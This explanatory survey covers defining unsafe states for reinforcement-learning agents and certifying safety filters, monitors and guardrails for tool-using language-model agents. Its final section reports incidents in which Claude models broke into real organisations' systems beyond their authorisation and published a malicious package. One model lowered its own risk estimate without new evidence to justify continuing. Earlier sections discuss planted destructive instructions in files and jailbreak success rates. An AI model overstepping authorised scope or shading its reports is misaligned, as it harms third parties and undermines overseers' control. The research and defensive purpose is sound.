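A learner that knows the demonstrator's dynamics can instead use the method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which generates lower-cost routes than the demonstrated ones. If the expert was optimal, each of these routes must contain an unsafe state. Every faster approach through the state five cells from the wall at speed 4 ends in the wall, so the learner can explain the expert's choice without forbidding that state. The method finds states that are guaranteed to be unsafe and generalises across dynamics,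 but the learner must know each task's cost function as well as the dynamics.

Sometimes engineers have a safety certificate for a simple model but need one for a more complicated system. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit margin to a control barrier function to cover the mismatch between the two systems, which don't need to have the same number of state variables. For the cars, carrying the strong car's boundary over to the ordinary car would require a margin of at least six cells at speed 5, but none at speed 1. A fixed margin of six cells would keep a slow car much further from the wall than necessary.

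### Rewards can transfer too

The conjecture compares constraints with rewards, and learned rewards can also carry over when the dynamics change. Suppose a driver always brakes 11 cells from the wall. The driver may dislike being close to walls or may have weak brakes. Observing a second driver with the same preferences and stronger brakes would help show which explanation is right.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward are enough to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, provided the experts' own dynamics differ sufficiently. Under some conditions, one expert is enough if the dynamics change only slightly. They also show that an earlier condition on how much the experts' dynamics must differ isn't sufficient when the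 learner sees only demonstrations instead of the experts' full policies.

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to choose carefully which dynamics to collect them under. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, then choose whichever dynamics should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

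The conjecture is therefore plausible when the goal changes, but constraints have no clear advantage over rewards when the dynamics change. A reward or a constraint learned from one demonstrator can depend on that demonstrator's dynamics, and using demonstrators with different dynamics can help in both cases.

### Reusing a learned sense of danger

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network to predict how many steps remain before an agent reaches an unsafe state, looking up to 80 steps ahead. The agent receives this prediction along with its ordinary observations. Even without transfer, adding the prediction raised CPO's average return on Safety Gym's goal-reaching task from 6.3 to 11.6 and lowered its safety cost during training from 16.1 to 14.9 per 1,000 steps.

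They then trained the network on a button-pressing task and reused it, unchanged, for goal-reaching. Agents with the transferred network learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than agents trained with ordinary CPO. But by the end of training, they did worse than agents whose network had learned on the goal-reaching task, because the two tasks have different hazards. Letting the transferred network continue learning closed this gap, and the agents still met the limit sooner.

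The network can miss dangers that develop slowly. Failure is already certain at the start of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state, but the network may classify the start as safe because the end is so many steps away. The backward reachable tube includes the whole track because it has no limit on the number of steps.

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) transferred a simpler definition. They trained an agent in a 10 by 10 grid with a moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm. They labelled states as unsafe if the agent had collided within two steps of leaving them, and trained a classifier to recognise these states. The classifier used only the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them, so it could work in a grid with a different layout.

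In three new 15 by 15 grids, a hand-written safe policy took over whenever the classifier detected danger. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs with each of two standard learning algorithms.

| New grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA alone | SARSA with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
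| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents also reached their goals more often. But only the safe policy could make the agent wait in place, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra action rather than the classifier.

Rules about order are harder to transfer. Cho and colleagues learned temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations and trained new policies to follow them in unfamiliar environments. The navigation task used a larger area with different coloured regions, and a wiping robot had to wipe wavy surfaces. In a third task, a gripper had to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the two in contact. The holes were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, compared with at most 10 in training.

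An episode counted as a violation if even one step broke the true rule. All but one of the competing methods broke the rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, and the exception often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of peg episodes.

Much of the trouble seems to come from the new policies failing to follow the learned formula. In an example from the peg task, only 11.2% of runs that satisfied the formula broke the true rule. Across the four rules that Cho and colleagues tested, the average was 7.8%. A good definition therefore doesn't ensure safe behaviour if training lets the agent trade compliance for reward, as Lagrangian training can. The peg-task formula also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to use holes at three new angles after four hours of practice on each.

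### Staying safe on the old task

Learning a new task can destroy safe behaviour on the old one, even if the old definition of danger is still correct. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far the policy's parameters can move. The method starts with a safe policy for the old task and a function that gives the unsafe actions in each state. It then calculates a range around each parameter within which the policy provably still prefers safe actions. If training on the new task moves a parameter outside its range, the method resets it to the nearest end of that range.

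The proof uses a simple test. If at most $M$ actions are safe in any state that also has an unsafe action, the safe actions together must have a probability above

$$\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

Suppose three actions are safe and one is unsafe, so the threshold is 75%. If the combined probability of the safe actions is above 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe action has a probability below 25%. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore take a safe one.

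Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and moved the holes for the new task. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary training and with EWC, which discourages changes to parameters important for the old task. The table shows averages over ten runs after training on the new lake.

| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Success, new lake |
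|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that is safe in 88% of dangerous states can still fail in nine episodes out of ten, because one bad choice on its usual route is enough to cause failure. SafeAdapt also preserved safety on larger lakes, though it performed modestly worse on the new task at 8 by 8 cells.

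The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the agent can still fall into the new lake's holes while learning about it. SafeAdapt also assumes that every dangerous state has a safe action, where "safe" means only that the next step can't cause failure. For the coarse car at speed 4, braking five cells from the wall passes this test but leads to a state where every action causes a crash. The engineer would have to compute the tube first and label all actions that enter it as unsafe.

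### New sensors and new harms

Replacing a range sensor with a camera doesn't move the wall, so the failure set is still correct, but the agent needs a new way to recognise the states in it. Before Mani and colleagues could transfer their network, they had to give the two tasks the same inputs. Safety Gym normally provides separate distance readings for each type of object, and the tasks contain different types. Mani and colleagues replaced these with one set of readings that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

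They also tried three kinds of sensor on the goal-reaching task, training a new agent and network for each. With distance readings, the average return was 11.6 and the average cost per 1,000 steps was 14.9. Depth images gave 9.4 and 16.6, and colour images gave 8.1 and 17.0. The definition of harm stayed the same, so these differences show how much harder it is to learn danger from images.

Changing what counts as harm changes the failure set and usually the tube too. For example, if the wall gets a rubber bumper that makes contact at speed 1 acceptable, the coarse car with ordinary brakes at speed 4 can start braking six cells away instead of seven. A critic that covers many failure sets, like the one in *AnySafe*, can allow for such changes.

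A change in how much harm is acceptable can be easier to handle. Mani and colleagues trained their network with a cost limit of 10, but it was also useful with other limits, without further training. It predicts the time until an unsafe state, and this prediction doesn't refer to the limit.

### What survives, and why

| What the designers reuse | New goal | New dynamics | New sensors | New meaning of harm |
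|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure set | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid, but the agent must learn to detect it | Rewrite |
| Backward reachable tube and its filter | Still valid | Recompute | Tube still valid, but the filter may need retraining | Recompute |
| Penalty | Recalculate if the range of rewards changes | Recalculate if failure can take longer | Same size | Apply to the new failure set and check the size |
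| Constraint learned from demonstrations | Valid where the demonstrations covered enough states | Plan around it again, perhaps too cautiously | Retrain | Collect new demonstrations |
| Predicted steps to danger | Useful, but better after further training | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain, unless only the cost limit changes |

Definitions of unsafe states that work with new goals do so mostly because they don't depend on the goal. Even a crude rule can work this way. If the coarse car brakes whenever the wall is less than 16 cells away, it never crashes, whatever its goal, although it may stop too far from the wall to be useful. Entezami and colleagues' classifier prevented most collisions in new grids, although it had no guarantee.

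Rigour matters more when the dynamics change. The 16-cell rule may fail with weaker brakes, and it gives no way to work out the new distance. An engineer can calculate that distance from the failure set and a model of the new brakes. Rigour also makes the conditions for reuse explicit, as in Oh and colleagues' requirement that the dynamics and failure set stay the same. But a rigorous definition can still be dangerous if someone ignores those conditions. For example, the strong car's tube is correct for that car but permits a crash if it is used for the other one.

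None of these experiments measures the two effects separately. A direct test would define the same danger in three ways: as a hand-written rule, as a failure set with a computed tube, and as a penalty within the reward. It would then change the goal and the dynamics one at a time. If keeping the definition separate from the reward matters for new goals, the rule and the tube should prevent failures about equally well after the goal changes, while the penalty should sometimes fail. If rigour matters for new dynamics, such as different brakes, only the recomputed tube should remain reliable after the dynamics change.

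## Unsafe states for language-model agents that use tools

An agent built on a large language model reads a text request, such as one to tidy a company's files, and calls a software tool, such as one that reads or deletes a file. The software runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model then chooses its next call.

### States, actions and failures in text

Unsafe states are hard to identify under the most obvious definition of state, the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and results so far, because a long transcript almost never occurs twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Nobody can list the unsafe ones, and logs of past transcripts are unlikely to contain the agent's current one.

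An action can be a single token, a whole reply or a tool call. The tool call is the natural unit for preventing harm in the world, because nothing outside the transcript changes until the software runs the call.

The text of a tool call isn't enough to tell whether the call is harmful, because the same delete command might remove a temporary file in one folder and a company's only customer records in another. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines failure by outcomes rather than text. For a shopping assistant, the failure set could be all states in which the user's bank balance is below their monthly cost of living.

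### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce the transcript to a short list of yes-or-no facts that engineers choose. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already made a destructive call. These four facts give 16 states, however long the transcript becomes. With six types of action, there are 96 state-action pairs.

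The method rests on four assumptions:

- Once the facts and the action are known, the rest of the transcript doesn't affect the odds of the next state.
- Irreversible harm is an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave.
- The agent can always halt, which hands control to a person and is safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

A safety filter lists the actions that it permits in each state, always including halting. Let $W_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within $k$ more calls that any model behind the filter could cause. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after halting, and otherwise

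$$W_k(s) = \max_{\text{permitted } a}\ \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{k-1}(s').$$

This formula takes a maximum over actions, unlike the one for the car on ice, which took a minimum because it described the best possible driver. Companies replace their models every few months, and the filter has to work even for the worst model. If a permitted call does irreversible harm 1% of the time, a model that repeats it ten times has a 9.6% chance of doing such harm.

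The engineers don't know the probabilities $p$, so they estimate them from logs and allow for error. For each state-action pair, the margin is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^m-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of logged outcomes used, $m \ge 2$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the margins are too small. The calculation then moves up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous one.

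With $n = 4{,}000$, $m = 2$, $R = 100$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin added to the observed rate of harm is 3.2 percentage points. A call that did harm in 1% of the logs is therefore treated as having a 4.2% chance of harm, and the bound for ten calls rises from 9.6% to 35%. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ examples of a pair, the calculation assumes that the worst possible outcome is certain, so the logs don't have to contain any accidents. The engineers must choose $n$ before they look at the logs, because what an agent tries next depends on what happened earlier.

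The resulting bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$ for every model whose actions pass through the filter, so engineers can replace the model without recalculating the bound. To build the filter, the algorithm starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the bound is within a chosen risk budget, giving priority to actions that the task rarely needs. Forbidding everything except halting would always meet the budget, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task.

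### Zero unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a grid of 49 cells where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, within a budget of 10%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. The filter was cautious and forbade half of all state-action pairs. When they repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

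In the file-system test, the agent had to make an authorised change after getting confirmation. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent running under it caused harm every time. Another filter forbade every pair with fewer than ten examples, which was safe but ruled out 80% of all pairs. Baheri and Wei's filter was equally safe and forbade only about 4%.

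They then applied the same filter to language models' tool calls, without refitting it. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a planted instruction to do something destructive. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode. The table shows four of the seven agents, with 150 episodes each.

| Agent | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
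|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because it tended to skip the confirmation, but went back and got the confirmation after the filter refused its call. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the episode ended.

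None of the seven agents did any harm in 1,050 episodes, which is consistent with an average risk of up to 0.29%. Baheri and Wei built the sandbox themselves, though, and chose facts that capture every way of doing harm in it. The result confirms that the filter works when the facts are right, but it doesn't show whether engineers could find the right facts for a real company's computers.

### What people still write by hand

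People still have to choose the facts, the types of action, the states that count as harm, the possible outcomes of each call, the length of the task and the risk budget. Mistakes in the facts or the possible outcomes can make the certificate wrong.

Suppose the harm is losing the only copy of a file, and the engineers forget to record whether a backup exists. In the logs, a careful agent always made a backup first, so none of its 4,000 deletions caused harm. With the margin above, the calculated risk of each deletion is at most 3.2%. But a new model that deletes files without backing them up causes harm every time. Leaving out whether a backup exists also breaks the assumption that the environment responds to every model in the same way.

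Engineers can look for missing facts by testing whether earlier states help predict the next one. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs with enough data. But it would detect no problem in the backup example, because every logged deletion had the same history. Baheri and Wei stress that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but never that it is adequate.

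The bound can also allow for small omissions. If the hidden history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most $\eta$ across all outcomes, the bound for $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For ten calls, $\eta = 0.01$ can add five percentage points, the whole risk budget in the file-system test.

Leaving out a possible outcome can be worse. If the engineers list only one outcome for a call, the method treats that outcome as certain and adds no margin, whatever the logs contain. Listing too many outcomes is safe but makes the filter stricter.

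Even a well-chosen fact may be hard to check. Software can look up which directory the agent is in, but deciding whether a customer's email amounts to confirmation requires interpretation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists such fallible judgements among the problems that set agents apart from ordinary programs, and states that it does not use "certified" to mean safe in every sense. *Soteria* (2026) also relies on written conditions, giving each tool a contract that states what must be true of its inputs before a call and of its results afterwards.

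*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also uses facts chosen by experts, but it models how one agent usually behaves. Its monitor steps in when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59%. Stopping it whenever the estimate fell below 90% reduced unsafe behavior to 3%, but also reduced completion to 10%. Warning it and letting it reconsider resulted in 14% unsafe behavior and 48% completion. This approach suits an agent that won't change, but a new model might behave differently and would need new data. The experiments used only 30 runs per task, while the formal guarantee for these tasks required at least 530.

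### When stopping helps

Baheri and Wei's filter can always fall back on halting, but agents rarely stop on their own. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 language models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they must quit, for example if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40.

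Helpfulness, as scored by another language model, fell by only 0.03 on average, but most models started at about 1 out of 3, so it had little room to fall. Some models hardly responded to the instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit, so a prompt is a much weaker safeguard than a filter that can end the task itself.

Halting isn't always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

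### Learning a boundary inside the model

Where nobody can write down the relevant facts, a method can learn the boundary from examples. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, do this with the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. They treat writing as a constrained MDP in which each token is an action. Their method, SaP, has three steps:

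1. Run text labelled safe or unsafe through the model and record its internal numbers at one layer.
2. Train a small network to turn these numbers into features $f$, along with a set of limits $\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k$. Text counts as safe if it meets every limit.
3. While the model writes, check the limits before each token. If the text breaks one, change the internal numbers as little as possible to bring it back inside.

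Suppose two features have the limits $f_1 \le 0.6$ and $f_1 + f_2 \le 1$. Text at $(0.5, 0.7)$ meets the first limit but breaks the second, so the method must reduce the sum by 0.2. The safe region is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. The idea comes from Lindner and colleagues' work on safe demonstrators. Calculating their safe set exactly would take far too long with thousands of internal numbers, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead, without a comparable guarantee.

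SaP was trained on examples of the three most effective of nine kinds of prompt designed to make a model produce harmful text, then tested against all nine. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. However, SaP made Ministral's replies incoherent under many attacks, so some of Ministral's improvement may come from useless answers instead of sensible refusals.

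An ordinary neural network classified 97% of the Llama2 examples correctly, compared with 91% for the polytope, but was less effective at steering the model away from harmful replies. As with the robot and the open bag of sweets, correct labels were not enough to make a filter useful.

Later methods draw more on control theory. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) computes a backward reachable tube of prompts and partial replies that lead to harmful text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers with learned barrier functions and reports a trade-off between safety and task performance.

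All these methods judge text, which suits harms that consist of text, such as dangerous instructions. They are less suited to tool calls. If nothing in the transcript mentions a backup, the model's internal numbers can't show whether deleting a file will destroy the only copy.

### Predicting harm and recovering from it

Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail, ReGuard, on what happens after the agent acts. In their shopping test, the agent must get a cart under a budget of $50 and can remove only a few items before checkout. The signed function is the budget minus the cart's total. Suppose the cart holds eight items at $12 each. With four removals left, the agent can still get the total down to $48. With three left, the lowest total it can reach is $60, so failure is unavoidable even before checkout.

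ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Like the reachability filter for the bag of sweets, it learns a safety value and a recovery policy. The recovery policy takes over when the safety value of a proposed action is too low.

In the main test, a simulated car received a written description of its surroundings and chose its steering from a short list. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version that was given the car's true state reached the goal in 85% of runs and failed in 13%. GPT-4o, without special training, reached the goal in 32%.

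Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail that checked only whether the next action would cause a failure and, if so, stopped the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, whereas a real car would still be moving. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, since the guardrail usually detected the danger too late for any recovery. ReGuard, trained only once, had the highest success rate with all three language models tested as drivers.

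ReGuard was overconfident about which actions it could recover from. It correctly approved 99% of those it could, but caught only 56% of those it couldn't. In the shopping test, it succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the same model without the training and seven for GPT-4o. Eight carts are too few to show much.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver. It gave advice at 62% of steps, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. But the researchers had given ReGuard the steering direction to recommend, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

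ReGuard suits tasks that engineers can simulate well, and SaP needs only labelled text. Neither gives a bound like Baheri and Wei's. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack reliable simulators, and that their guardrail works for only one definition of failure at a time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* addresses the second problem for robots by letting the user describe the failure set in words.

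### Not knowing whether the system is real

In a simulation, an agent can do things that would be seriously harmful in a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models confused real systems with simulated ones. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

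In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. But when Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only 1% of its actions.

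A definition of failure has to cover the agent's uncertainty about whether a system is real. If $p$ is the probability that the system is real and $q$ is the probability that an action would do irreversible harm if it is, the risk is $pq$. With $p = 5\%$ and $q = 1$, the risk is 5%, so a limit of 1% forbids the action. The agent can't gain reassurance by trying the action in many steps of the same task, because the system is either real throughout the task or not at all.

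The agent's own estimate of $p$ is a poor basis for this calculation, because an agent that can lower $p$ without new evidence can bring almost any action under the limit. Mythos 5 answered 5% when asked how likely its target was to be real. When asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less" without any new evidence.

Monitoring software can be misled too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the instructions, tool calls and results.

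It is more useful for a filter to check whether the people in charge have authorised the agent to act on a particular system than whether that system is real. A filter that treated every system as real until something other than the agent established otherwise would also forbid the task in a security exercise. None of the four sets of instructions specified which systems were in scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company, both unchanged and with different information added. The model accessed the company's system in 69% of unchanged replays and 67% of replays with further evidence that the company was real. A notice prohibiting access cut this to 23%, and that access was mostly limited to reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

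Authorisation also matters when the agent is supposed to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions.

Telling an agent what is in scope does not reliably keep it within scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A filter that checks every call against a list of authorised systems doesn't depend on how recently the model was reminded of the rule.

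The incidents also contradict two assumptions behind Baheri and Wei's certificate. Engineers who believed that the exercise had no internet connection would probably have listed "the request fails" as the only outcome of contacting an outside system, and the method would have certified such requests as harmless. Halting also wasn't always possible. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented this. During the same run, the model tried to abandon the task seven more times and also broke into another organisation's system.

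This behaviour is difficult to test for because a safe test has to be a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't show what they would do in a real system that they mistook for a simulation. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may make models too ready to assume they are in one.

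Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test or training run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. This hand-written rule works whether or not the model believes the internet is real.
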